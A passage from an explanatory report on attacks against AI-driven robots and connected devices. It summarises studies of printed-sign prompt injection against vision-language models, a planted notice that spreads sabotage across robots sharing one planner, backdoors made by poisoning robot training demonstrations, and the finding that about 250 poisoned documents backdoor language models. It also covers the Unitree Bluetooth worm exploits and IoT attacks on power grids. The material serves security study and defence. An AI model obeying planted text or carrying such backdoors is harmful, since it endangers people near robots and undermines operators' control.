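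An attacker would also need more homes than calculated above, because switching on a heater that is already running adds no demand. If only a third of the hijacked homes had a suitable heater that was off, the attacker would need 4.5 million homes. The heaters would also have to start within seconds of one another. If the same 3 GW were added evenly over an hour, demand would rise by 50 MW a minute, and operators would have time to bring in more generators.

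### Two groups of researchers disagree about blackouts

In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated what an attacker could do with many hijacked high-power appliances. They assumed the attacker already controlled the devices. By their figures, a typical air conditioner uses 1 kW and an electric water heater 5 kW. They estimated that an attacker could control as much as 35 GW of demand through smart thermostats in North American homes, if the attacker took over every thermostat and each one controlled two air conditioners.

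They studied five kinds of attack:

- a sudden change in demand that pushes the frequency beyond safe limits;
- a surge that disrupts the restart of a grid after a blackout;
- a change in demand that overloads power lines, so that one failure leads to others;
- an overload of the lines that connect neighbouring grids;
- a slow rise that forces the operator to buy expensive reserve power.

In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of the load. An attacker could cause that rise by switching on about 210,000 air conditioners. In a much smaller model, with nine connection points and 315 MW of demand, a rise of about 30% made all the generators disconnect. That would take 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters. An attacker might also raise demand to make money. A 5% rise at peak hours increased the cost of generation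 by 20%, and some of that extra cost is income for the owners of reserve power stations.

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) replied that these simulations left out important protections. One is under-frequency load shedding, in which relays automatically disconnect some customers when the frequency falls too far, while sparing hospitals and other critical users. This reduces demand before the generators have to disconnect to protect themselves. Huang and colleagues simulated a 15% rise in demand on the same nine-point model. It caused a blackout without load shedding, but when the relays disconnected 15% of the load, the frequency recovered and every generator and line kept working.

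They also objected to how the earlier study treated power lines. That study removed a line as soon as it exceeded its rated capacity, but a real relay trips after a delay that depends on the size of the overload. A moderately overloaded line heats up and sags, but it can often carry the extra power for a while.

Huang and colleagues then simulated a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The grid's operator required them to keep its name and layout secret, so other researchers cannot easily check the results.

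| Change in demand | 1 kW air conditioners needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise | 822,000 | Frequency settles near 59.9 Hz and no protection acts |
| 10% rise | Over 8 million | Relays disconnect 5% of the load; no further lines become overloaded |
| Rise followed by a fall, with control of 20% of demand | About 16 million | Frequency overshoots to 61.7 Hz; no generator disconnects immediately |
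| 30% rise | About 24 million | Relays disconnect 25% of the load, and parts of the grid run at different frequencies |
| 30% fall | About 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects and the frequency returns close to 60 Hz |

The third result is less reassuring than it looks, because a frequency that stayed at 61.7 Hz would still disconnect generators after 30 seconds. In the settings Huang and colleagues used, generators disconnect immediately at 61.8 Hz and after 30 seconds at 61.6 Hz or above.

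An attacker could also repeat the cycle until the relays had no customers left to disconnect. The researchers calculate that this would take at least five rounds, because a 10% rise in demand makes the relays disconnect 5% of the load, and the Texas rules they followed set aside 25% for disconnection. Each round would cut power to some of the devices the attacker controls.

The two groups disagree most sharply about the 1% attack in Poland. Under the N-1 criterion, operators must run their grids so that they keep working normally after losing any single component, such as a large power station or a line. Huang and colleagues point out that Texas holds at least 2,700 MW in reserve for this purpose, while 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 MW. They infer that the modelled Polish grid did not satisfy N-1. Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a rise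 in demand spread over many places sends power along different lines from those affected by the loss of one power station, so a grid can pass the N-1 test and still overload.

Huang and colleagues make the stronger case when the extra demand is spread evenly across a large, well-run grid. A 1% rise in demand everywhere should raise the flow on most lines by about 1%, and few lines are close enough to their limits for that to matter. But they assumed an even spread in all their main simulations and left attacks concentrated in one area for later work. They also acknowledge that past blackouts have begun when a wrongly configured relay failed to act, and their simulations exclude such failures.

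Later researchers have paid more attention to location. In *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, Lakshminarayana, Adhikari and Maple (2020) derived a formula for the smallest change in load that makes the frequency unsafe, and developed a method for finding the places where an attack does most harm. A defender can use the same mathematics to calculate the smallest amount of load to secure at those places, so a grid operator would not have to secure every heater in the country. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) is a case study of a 36-point model of Great Britain's grid, which is separate from the continental one and much smaller. It cites work that uses rare-event sampling to look for damaging attacks on grids that do satisfy N-1. Huang and colleagues considered such damage unlikely.

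When the protections work in the simulations, the result is far better than a blackout that takes days to repair, but the attacker still cuts power to many homes and businesses. In the 10% case, the relays disconnect about 4 GW of demand.

### Solar inverters and vendor services

The frequency formula depends on the difference between supply and demand, so removing 3 GW of generation has the same initial effect as adding 3 GW of load. Rooftop solar panels are therefore relevant too. Each installation has an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current, and many inverters connect to a vendor's online service.

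If such a service can change the inverters' settings as well as monitor them, it is a more dangerous shared component than a calendar. Whoever controlled it could send one command to every connected inverter at once, without waiting for users to read an invitation or say "thank you". At 5 kW each, 600,000 rooftop systems at full output would supply 3 GW. The attacker would need sunshine, because the inverters produce nothing at night and shutting them off then would not reduce the supply.

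Solar power could also make the grid's defences less effective. Panels have no heavy rotor, so the grid may have less inertia on a sunny afternoon when few conventional power stations are running. Load shedding also works less well if the relays disconnect a district whose rooftop panels are still sending power to the rest of the grid. All of this assumes that an attacker controls a large vendor service, and doesn't show how hard it would be to gain that control. Attackers have already targeted wind and solar sites in Poland, as discussed later.

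Attackers don't need an AI agent to reach the inverters through a vendor, but an agent that managed the inverters and read outside messages, like the one in the pumping example, would give them another way in.

### Which conditions the home case meets

The Gemini experiment met the first two conditions in a working product, at least until Google's fixes. Text from an outsider reached the agent, and the agent had the authority to operate windows, a boiler and lights.

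The third condition holds only in part. Gemini's users share the same models and service, so an invitation that works in one home would probably work in many others. But the researchers attacked only their own accounts, and each victim had to receive the text, ask about the calendar and then reply. Those replies would come at different times of day, so an attacker could spy on people or open their windows but could not move a grid's frequency. The shared service also helped the defenders, because Google could change it remotely for all users.

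Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the target. In the experiment, the window stayed open until someone closed it, and no local protection prevented this. A boiler normally has a thermostat that limits how hot it gets, no matter who switched it on. For a large grid, Huang and colleagues' results suggest that reserves and load shedding would usually prevent a blackout, although some customers would lose power. A small grid, or one that had already lost a major line, would have less protection.

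## Robots redirected through their AI model

The text that hijacked Gemini arrived in a calendar invitation. A robot with a camera also takes in any words in front of it, so an attacker might hijack it with a printed sign. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *CHAI* on drones and vehicles whose plans come from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. CHAI stands for "command hijacking against embodied AI", where embodied AI means AI that acts through a physical body.

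Earlier attacks of this kind used conversation. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), mentions two projects from 2024, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, which used jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's refusals) to make robots behave dangerously. Jailbreaking requires a way to give the robot instructions, whereas the attacker in Burbano and colleagues' work only has to put a sign where the robot will see it.

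### Why a model may obey a sign

A vision-language model converts the camera image and its written task into the same kind of internal representation, so the weakness behind the Gemini attack extends to words on a stranger's placard. In such an attack, as Liu, Guo and colleagues describe it, the camera and text recognition work correctly, but the model then treats the text as a command, so a sharper camera would not help.

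Robots in public places need to read some text, so makers can't have the model ignore all of it. Road workers direct traffic with hand-held signs, for example, and Burbano and colleagues point to videos of driverless cars struggling to understand these signs.

The model's own explanations suggest that it can treat a sign as evidence as well as an order. In a test with a robotic vehicle, OpenAI's GPT-4o noticed a sign on the vehicle ahead and noted that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign as a suggestion that going forward was safe. (A model's stated reasons may not be what actually produced its answer.)

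### Four tests with misleading signs

The attacker in these tests knows the robot's task and the operator's standing instructions to its AI model, and can try out signs on the same model beforehand. The attacker cannot touch the robot or tamper with its camera.

That preparation matters because simple attempts often fail. A driving system still stopped for pedestrians when someone held up a sign urging it onward, but it went when the same words were shown in different colours. The researchers therefore had a second language model suggest wordings, and a search program picked the combination of wording and colours that worked on the most pictures of a scene. Wording made a bigger difference than colour. In one test, good colours with a poor wording succeeded 6% of the time, a good wording in plain colours 26%, and the two together 73%.

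They tested four systems:

- A drone has to make an emergency landing and must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The sign is on the crowded roof.
- DriveLM, a research system for self-driving cars, is waiting while people cross the road. The sign is meant to make it drive on or turn.
- CloudTrack, which helps drones find objects from a description, is looking for a police car. The sign is on a civilian car.
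- A real robotic vehicle faces another vehicle that blocks its path. The sign is on the obstacle or beside it.

Each system ran once with GPT-4o and once with InternVL2.5, a smaller model that anyone can download. The table gives the share of pictures for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three systems, these pictures were not used to design the sign.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
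|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL made poor driving decisions even with no sign present. It gave the attacker's answer for a third of the driving pictures, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to redirect because it reads text better. If they are right, robots could become more vulnerable as they get better at reading, unless their makers also teach them when to ignore text.

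For the real vehicle, the researchers photographed the printed signs through the robot's camera in different positions and lighting, and scored the command that the model gave for each photograph. The results show that the attack works despite poor light and lens distortion, but they don't measure collisions. In a simulated version of the drone landing, by contrast, the drone carried out the model's choice. It always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but a sign sent it to the hazardous roof in 92% of runs, even though its height and viewing angle kept changing.

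Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also redirected the driving system. An attacker could use this to make a sign less obvious to passers-by who don't know the language.

### One planted notice, several robots

A sign normally affects only the machines that see it, but when one model plans for several robots, a sign seen by one can affect the others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studies a system in which up to three simulated robots tidy a kitchen. A single language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives all the robots' observations in one prompt and replies with an action for each robot.

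The attacker wanted the robots to break a mug and an egg, or to put a knife in the microwave. The researchers planted text in either the robots' task description or a robot's observations, as if its camera had read a notice on the counter. They inserted the text directly, so the model always received it without errors. A real camera would sometimes misread a notice, so the researchers' success rates are an upper limit.

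The first tests used one robot. A plain order planted among its observations achieved 20% of the attacker's goals for the mug and egg, while a fake safety notice achieved 70%. Longer sabotage succeeded less often. Across three ways of wording the planted observations, the average share of goals achieved fell from 63% for the mug and egg to 15% for the knife, which took four steps in the right order. In 10 of 80 runs, the robot finished both its own job and the attacker's, so an owner who checked only whether the groceries were in the fridge would not have noticed the sabotage.

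The next tests had two robots, Alice and Bob. When the researchers planted the fake notice only among Alice's observations, Bob joined in the sabotage in all five runs. Bob did most of it, averaging 2.0 harmful actions per run to Alice's 0.6. The model had assigned the extra job to Bob and left Alice to put away the food, so anyone investigating the broken mug would probably have examined Bob first, even though the fake notice came through Alice.

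When the notice was among Bob's observations instead, Alice never joined in. Nagaraja and colleagues say this is because Alice comes first in the prompt, so the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reads the notice. This is doubtful, because a language model takes in the whole prompt before it starts its reply. The model may instead tend to give extra jobs to robots lower on the list. When both robots had the notice, Bob still did three times as much damage as Alice. Either explanation fits the researchers' advice to put robots that read untrusted material last.

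They then gave each robot its own call, containing only its own observations. The robots still shared a planner, a task list and a memory. With the notice planted for Alice alone, the results were:

| | Shared call | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Bob joined the sabotage | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Attacker's goals achieved by the two robots together | 90% | 50% |

Alice accounted for the remaining 50%, because separate calls don't stop a robot from obeying text in its own observations. When both robots had the notice, Bob took part in every run under either arrangement.

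The shared-call test in this table repeats the earlier one in which Bob joined in all five times. With only five runs, chance would produce a split at least as favourable as three to zero about once in 12 attempts, even if separate calls made no difference. A further test with three robots and separate calls also found no spread, so the benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers also looked for ways round the defence. They tried eleven new wordings once each, and none made Bob do any damage. A twelfth presented the sabotage as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying. It reached Bob through the shared memory, and in one of five runs Bob broke the egg after finishing its own work. Separate memories would close this route, but the robots use the shared one to coordinate.

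The shared call is a small example of the third condition, a shared component. If a company used one call to plan for robots in many buildings, a notice in one building might cause damage in the others. But companies already have good reasons to keep their customers' data separate, so the danger seems greater for a team of robots in one warehouse or hospital.

### Traps made by moving objects

An attacker may not need words to make a robot do something dangerous. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) rearranged the objects around a robot without changing its instructions, model or cameras. For example, a robot told to clear a desk can safely pick up a book unless something heavy is resting on it. Each test compared a safe layout, a trap and a control, in which the same objects stood in places as unusual as in the trap but created no danger. In the book example, the control might have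 the heavy object beside the book.

In simulation, five robot models set off an average of 83.4% of the traps. In the controls, each model caused the hazard at most 1.4% of the time. The models usually acted exactly the same in the trap as in the safe layout, although they had identified the right object. People shown 30 of the scenes judged the danger correctly about 96% of the time.

The results were similar on physical robots. Three models set off 82.4% of the traps in 420 trials, compared with 1.2% in the controls. These robots were not very capable, since they completed only 59% of the tasks in safe layouts.

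Liu, Lei and colleagues also built a guard, a separate vision-language model that checks the scene and the proposed action and blocks the action if it predicts harm. They trained it on examples from their collection of traps. The guard reduced the physical robots' rate from 82.4% to 19.5% and hardly changed their success in safe layouts. It was weakest when an obstacle stood between the robot and its target, where the robots still caused a collision in 35% to 50% of trials.

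Some of the seven kinds of trap look more like accidents than attacks. One involves gripping a bottle too shallowly and another carrying a cup too fast, and it isn't obvious how an attacker would cause either by moving objects. The heavy object on the book is more convincing as an attack, though a careless colleague could leave the same trap. An attacker would also have to visit the site and guess what the robot will do next, all to cause one accident. *EnvTrap* matters more for the fourth condition, because a model that repeats a harmless action after the action has become dangerous is a poor last defence against a bad command.

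### Backdoors in models that move robots

An attacker can also corrupt the model before anyone installs it. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot doing a task correctly. An attacker who can tamper with these recordings can add a few in which a chosen mark is visible and the robot moves wrongly. This creates a backdoor in the trained model, which then makes the robot move wrongly when the mark is in view.

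*BadVLA* (2025) was an early attack on such models. It requires access to the model's internals, according to *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that requires only the ability to add poisoned demonstrations to the training data.

It takes advantage of a way of saving time. Many models plan a batch of movements from one look at the scene, and the robot completes the batch before the model looks again. Each movement is a change from the arm's current position, so small errors add up:

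E = δ1 + δ2 + … + δK ≈ K · δ

where

- E is the arm's distance from its intended position at the end of the batch;
- δ1, δ2 and so on are the errors in the individual movements, all in the same direction;
- K is the number of movements in the batch;
- δ is the average error.

If each of 50 movements is off by 1 millimetre, the arm ends up 5 centimetres from its target, enough to miss a cup. A model that looked again after every movement could correct itself. The attack became much more effective when Xu and colleagues increased the batch from one movement to four. They also made the error grow gradually, because a sudden jerk might alert software that monitors the arm.

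They tested two models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and poisoned one demonstration per task, or about 2% of the total.

| Model | Tasks completed, no poisoning | Tasks completed, poisoned but no trigger | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% |

"Attack success" means the proportion of normally successful tasks that fail when the trigger appears. With the trigger, VLA-Adapter's completion rate fell from 95.3% to about 6%. The attacker makes the robot fail but does not choose how it fails. For example, the robot might put a bowl beside the plate instead of on it. In a factory, even small failures like this could stop production.

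*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes an attack meant to give more control over the robot. The poisoned demonstrations show the robot completing a different task, which the attacker chooses. In one test, the researchers replaced five of 500 demonstrations, or 1%. *State Backdoor* (2026) comes closer to real conditions by training on recordings of physical robots. It covers five tasks, including opening a drawer and pressing a button, with 100 recordings for each. The main tests poison 10% of the data.

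### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Poisoning 1% or 2% of the training data is easy when there are 500 demonstrations, but it would be impractical if the data were a large part of the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on data that included documents teaching the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

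At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which included far more clean text. If the attacker had needed to poison the same share of the training text in both, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that shapes a model's behaviour. In that case, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

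None of the robot studies described here tests whether this result carries over to models that control movement. The fine-tuning result suggests it might, because developers usually make a robot model by fine-tuning an existing vision-language model. But when Xu and colleagues halved the poisoning to 1%, some tasks had no poisoned example, and the attack became much less successful. The number of poisoned examples needed may therefore grow with the variety of tasks, even if it doesn't grow with the amount of data. Their experiment can't show whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters, because the total amount of data stayed the same and both fell together. A proper test would keep, say, ten poisoned demonstrations and increase the clean ones from 500 to 50,000.

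### How far a sign and a backdoor can reach

A sign affects only the machines that see it, and only until someone takes it down, but the same design can work in many places. For the drone landing with GPT-4o, signs that Burbano and colleagues had tuned to several pictures worked on 71% of new pictures, compared with 48% for signs tuned to a single picture. An attacker could print many copies of a design tuned to several pictures, or show it on hacked digital billboards. They would still need people or displays wherever they wanted robots to misbehave.

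A backdoor is copied along with the model, so one act of tampering could put it in a whole fleet, without the firmware flaw that lets Unitree robots infect one another. Removing it is also harder, because the maker has to suspect that it exists, train or obtain a clean model, and update every robot.

A simultaneous attack is still difficult because each copy has to encounter its trigger. A rare mark will probably go unnoticed in testing, but the attacker then has to show it to each robot. The robots will encounter a more common trigger without the attacker's help, but testers may also find it.

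If a mark turns up by chance in one of every 10,000 tasks, a maker who tests 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of encountering it. A fleet of 10,000 robots that each do 100 tasks a day would encounter it about 100 times a day. The resulting failures would be scattered across the fleet at different hours and easy to mistake for ordinary unreliability.

A trigger date, like the one in the pump example, would reach every robot at once. But a vision-language-action model typically receives images, the robot's position and an instruction, not the date. The attacker could instead use a phrase in the instruction as the trigger and send it to all the robots through a central dispatch system, but they would first have to break into that system.

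### Simulation and the attacker's access

Most of these experiments took place in simulation. The best physical evidence comes from *EnvTrap*, in which real robots knocked things over, but it concerns the attack with the shortest reach. Liu, Guo and colleagues argue that researchers should follow an attack through to its effect on the surroundings, since a model's agreement to do something harmful doesn't prove that harm will follow. By that standard, the simulated drone landing is more informative than the photographs from the real vehicle.

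The choice of models also weakens the evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were several generations old by late 2026, and newer models might resist planted text better. The vision-language-action models come mainly from research, and a company selling robots might test and filter its training data more carefully.

The assumption that attackers can reach the robot's surroundings is reasonable on a public street, but less so in a locked plant. Warehouses and hospitals fall in between because they admit visitors and deliveries, and a robot might read text that an attacker has put on a parcel label.

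Access to training data is harder to judge. Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a language model's training data, but a robot demonstration usually requires someone to operate a robot. But Xu and colleagues note that developers use large collections of recordings from many contributors. An attacker inside one contributing group could supply a few bad recordings without breaking into the company that trains the model. Souly and colleagues say an attacker might similarly infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data for language models, but that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less.

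The success rates for signs also don't account for safeguards outside the model. A car might have an emergency brake that uses only distance sensors, which could stop it before it hit the obstacle. A similar safeguard might not help the drone, because a system that checks only speed and height may not distinguish a descent onto a crowded roof from a normal landing. It would not help the police either, because a drone can follow the wrong car while flying safely.

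## Unitree robots that can infect one another

A misleading sign or a poisoned demonstration can make a robot misbehave by fooling its AI model. An intruder who controls the robot's computer doesn't need to fool the model, because that computer also drives the motors. Security researchers have disclosed two ways to take control of this computer in Unitree robots, and they say either could spread from robot to robot without human involvement.

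Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the first, UniPwn, on 20 September 2025. It affected two humanoids, the G1 and the H1, and two four-legged robots, the Go2 and the B2. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of. Olivier Laflamme disclosed the second, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. It affects the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the standard G1.

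### Shared keys and unchecked input

Both attacks begin with Bluetooth Low Energy, the short-range radio link through which an owner's phone gives a new robot its Wi-Fi details. UniPwn combined two kinds of flaw. Every affected robot had the same built-in encryption keys, so anyone who knew them could pass as the owner of any of the robots. The robots also failed to check the set-up information they received, so an attacker could use it to run commands with full control of the robot's computer. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software flaws, the affected models share firmware. This is why a humanoid and a robot dog had the same weakness.

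By 2026, each G1 EDU relied on its own key, which only Unitree's cloud service could unlock. But the service would unlock it for anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot, so having separate keys gave little protection. With the key, Laflamme could reach further flaws in the robot's set-up software and gain full privileges. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, classes the problem as missing authentication for a critical function and rates it high severity.

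Laflamme also found a separate way to break in over a network connection instead of Bluetooth. This attack exploits the service that runs the robot's AI chatbot, which did not properly check the files it accepted. It does not involve the chatbot's language model. He reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), a Russian-language report, and lists firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 as affected.

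### How far a worm could spread

A flaw is wormable if one infected machine can infect others without human action. Through this flaw, an infected robot could look for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and break into them, and each of those could do the same.

The evidence that Unitree robots can infect one another is weaker than the headlines suggest. Makris and Finisterre's published demonstration only rebooted a robot, and they described robot-to-robot infection as something the flaw made possible. Laflamme tested such infection on two G1 robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) says the attack passes to the next robot "and so on indefinitely", but this extrapolates from a single robot-to-robot infection.

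Arithmetic borrowed from the study of epidemics shows what is missing. The average number of robots that each infected robot goes on to infect is

R = k · v · s

where

- k is the number of other robots that come within range before someone cleans the infected one;
- v is the share of those robots that are still vulnerable;
- s is the chance that an attempt on a vulnerable robot succeeds.

If R is above 1, the infection tends to grow until it runs out of robots to infect. If R is below 1, it dies out after reaching about 1/(1 − R) robots on average, including the first.

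Suppose each infected robot in a warehouse meets four others, half of them are vulnerable and 80% of attempts succeed. Each infected robot then infects an average of 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6 others (R = 1.6), and the worm spreads. If the owner patches half of the vulnerable robots, R falls to 0.8 and an outbreak reaches about five robots on average. The owner can therefore stop an epidemic without patching every robot, but anyone nearby can still attack the unpatched ones.

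Laflamme's test shows that s is above zero in good conditions. It doesn't measure k or v, which depend on where people put the robots and how they maintain them. For example, k is zero for a household with one robot and no neighbours who own one. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* similarly says that UniPwn's real spread would depend on configuration, patching and operators' habits.

Bluetooth's short range would also limit a worm's spread. The worm might infect every robot in a warehouse, but it would reach a warehouse in another town only if someone moved an infected robot there, or if the worm could also spread over the internet.

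UniBLEed was also easier for Unitree to stop than UniPwn. A robot infected through UniPwn already had the keys to all the others, but one infected through UniBLEed needed the next robot's key, which the demonstration got from Unitree's cloud service. When Unitree changed the service in July 2026, the demonstration stopped working.

### Unitree's response and the state of the patches

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025. The company stopped replying in July, so they published. On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon.

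Eight months later, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported that Benn Jordan had run his own commands on a Unitree dog through its Wi-Fi set-up, the same part of the software that UniPwn exploited. This suggests that vulnerable robots were still around, though it doesn't prove that the fixes failed, because the dog may have had old firmware.

Unitree handled the 2026 disclosure much better. According to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026), it added the missing ownership check about two months after Laflamme's report and paid him a $5,000 reward. Laflamme described the cooperation as close to ideal. An attacker now needs access to an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, so anyone who collected keys before July could still use them on robots with the old firmware.

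The flaws in the robot itself are harder to fix remotely. When Laflamme published, nobody had confirmed which firmware version, if any, removed them. Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (4 December 2026). The update reportedly blocks the attack, but the same article notes that Laflamme had not checked it himself. HOL's tracking page, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* (2026), listed no fix and did not mark the flaw as exploited by criminals. HOL last checked the page's sources on 11 October. A cautious owner would install the update and still keep strangers out of range.

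Other manufacturers' robots also have unpatched flaws. In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of its 255 robot-specific entries (50%) had evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 over a network with no login and no action by the user. The database covers only flaws that people have found and published, and researchers have concentrated on Unitree partly because its robots are affordable. More expensive robots may have had less scrutiny.

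### Control without the model's consent

Developers can train a robot's model to refuse dangerous orders, which may help against a jailbreak or a planted sign. This training does nothing against someone who has full privileges on the computer that controls the G1's motors, because that person can command the motors directly without going through the model.

The intruder can also change the robot's models and software. Paganini reports that Laflamme's list of possible abuses includes replacing the G1's image-recognition models or planting backdoors in them, altering the software for perception and movement, and switching off collision detection. Laflamme did not report hurting anyone or running the robot into anything, so the list describes what full access should allow. But the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), and a fall or collision could injure someone.

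Local protections such as collision detection, and the speed and grip limits in RAND's proposals, don't work against a hijacker who can switch them off in software. An emergency brake would need its own circuit or processor that the attacker can't reach.

With full privileges, an attacker could also set a trigger date, because a program on the robot's computer can read the clock even if the model can't. A worm could therefore spread quietly for weeks and then make every infected robot act at the same time.

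What an attacker can do with a hijacked robot depends on the robot's abilities. Today, an attacker who wanted a hijacked G1 to walk to a particular valve and turn it would probably have to steer the robot or program its movements. If future robots can carry out such a task from a spoken sentence, the attacker won't have to do either.

A hijacked robot can also do damage without moving. Alias Robotics, a robot security company, studied the G1 in 2025 and concluded that attackers could use it for espionage and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China*. The robot sent status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The researchers also found that an AI agent built for hacking could run on the robot and go from surveying its surroundings to attacking the network there, according to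 Piacente's (2026) *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*.

That agent would be the attacker's tool, separate from whatever AI the robot uses for its work. The study makes it plausible that one hijacked robot could attack a network without a human operator, but it didn't involve a plant's control system.

### Reaching a fleet through its vendor

An attacker who wanted to control robots in many towns would do better to go through the maker's remote service than through Bluetooth. Two cases from 2026 show how a mistake in such a service can give access to a whole fleet, though the robots in those cases were only vacuum cleaners.

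In the first, a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. An AI coding assistant helped him work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. He extracted the digital token that proved he owned his vacuum, but the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports. He could reportedly steer many of them, watch through their cameras and see maps of people's homes. The connections were encrypted, but the servers did not properly restrict which machines a logged-in user could reach, according to Kumari's *DJI Romo security flaw exposed thousands of homes to remote access*.

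DJI says it found the problem in late January and fixed it with server updates on 8 and 10 February, according to صدى البلد's *ثغرة خطيرة تسمح بالتحكم عن بُعد في روبوتات التنظيف DJI Romo وكاميراتها*. Owners did not have to do anything. Kumari adds that at least one other flaw was still under review when the story broke.

In the second case, each Shark vacuum held a digital certificate for communicating with Amazon's cloud. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificate from one vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. An attacker would need physical access to one vacuum to extract its certificate, which Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* describes as a significant barrier. But the attacker can buy that vacuum in a shop and carry out the rest of the attack remotely.

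In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one region, and about 674,000 gave responses suggesting they could accept such commands. He took control of only one, a second vacuum he had bought for the purpose. He reported the flaw in March, and his records show that Shark's maker fixed it on 20 July, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

So a vendor's service can meet the third condition far more fully than a Bluetooth worm can. But the vacuums draw too little power to affect a grid much. If all 674,000 began charging at once and each drew 50 watts, demand would rise by about 34 MW, roughly 1% of the 3 GW in the earlier grid example. The same mistake in a service that controlled boilers or solar inverters would be much more serious.

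Attackers may be able to infect Unitree robots through firmware updates. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a weakness in how the company protects its firmware that could let an unauthorised person alter an update and have the robot still accept it. This appeared to affect every product Unitree offered as of 26 February 2026. An attacker would also have to deliver the altered update, and INCIBE knew of no publicly documented way to insert one into the update process. Someone who had broken into Unitree's update servers could do so, and could infect even robots that never come near another one.

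On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which restricts equipment on national security grounds, according to the Chinese-language report *大疆機器人吸塵器爆嚴重漏洞 數千家庭恐遭遠端監控* (商傳媒, 2026). The definition covers mobile, remotely operable machines heavier than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) that have sensors, a network link and software for tasks such as navigation. The listing will make it harder to get new foreign models approved. It may reduce the risk of deliberate sabotage by a foreign maker, but it does not fix robots already in use or stop an American company from making the same mistakes.

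### Fleet failures without an attacker

Azdoufal did not want to control anyone else's vacuum. DJI's servers gave him too much authority, and he could reach thousands of vacuums because they all depended on those servers. If his program had sent a "start" command to every device that answered, vacuums in 24 countries might have begun cleaning at once.

A fleet can also fail without an attack. Suppose a company sends 1,000 warehouse robots an update with a bug in how it handles dates. The robots pass their tests, then all stop at midnight on the last day of the month. Spare robots of the same model would stop too. Keeping some robots on the previous version would help, but it would leave known security flaws unpatched on them for longer.

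To warehouse staff, the midnight failure would look the same as a worm with a trigger date. Robots of the same model would stop everywhere at once, and staff would need to inspect the software to find out whether anyone had planned it. In either case, the first useful step is to stop the robots safely and get essential work done without them.

### Robots near infrastructure

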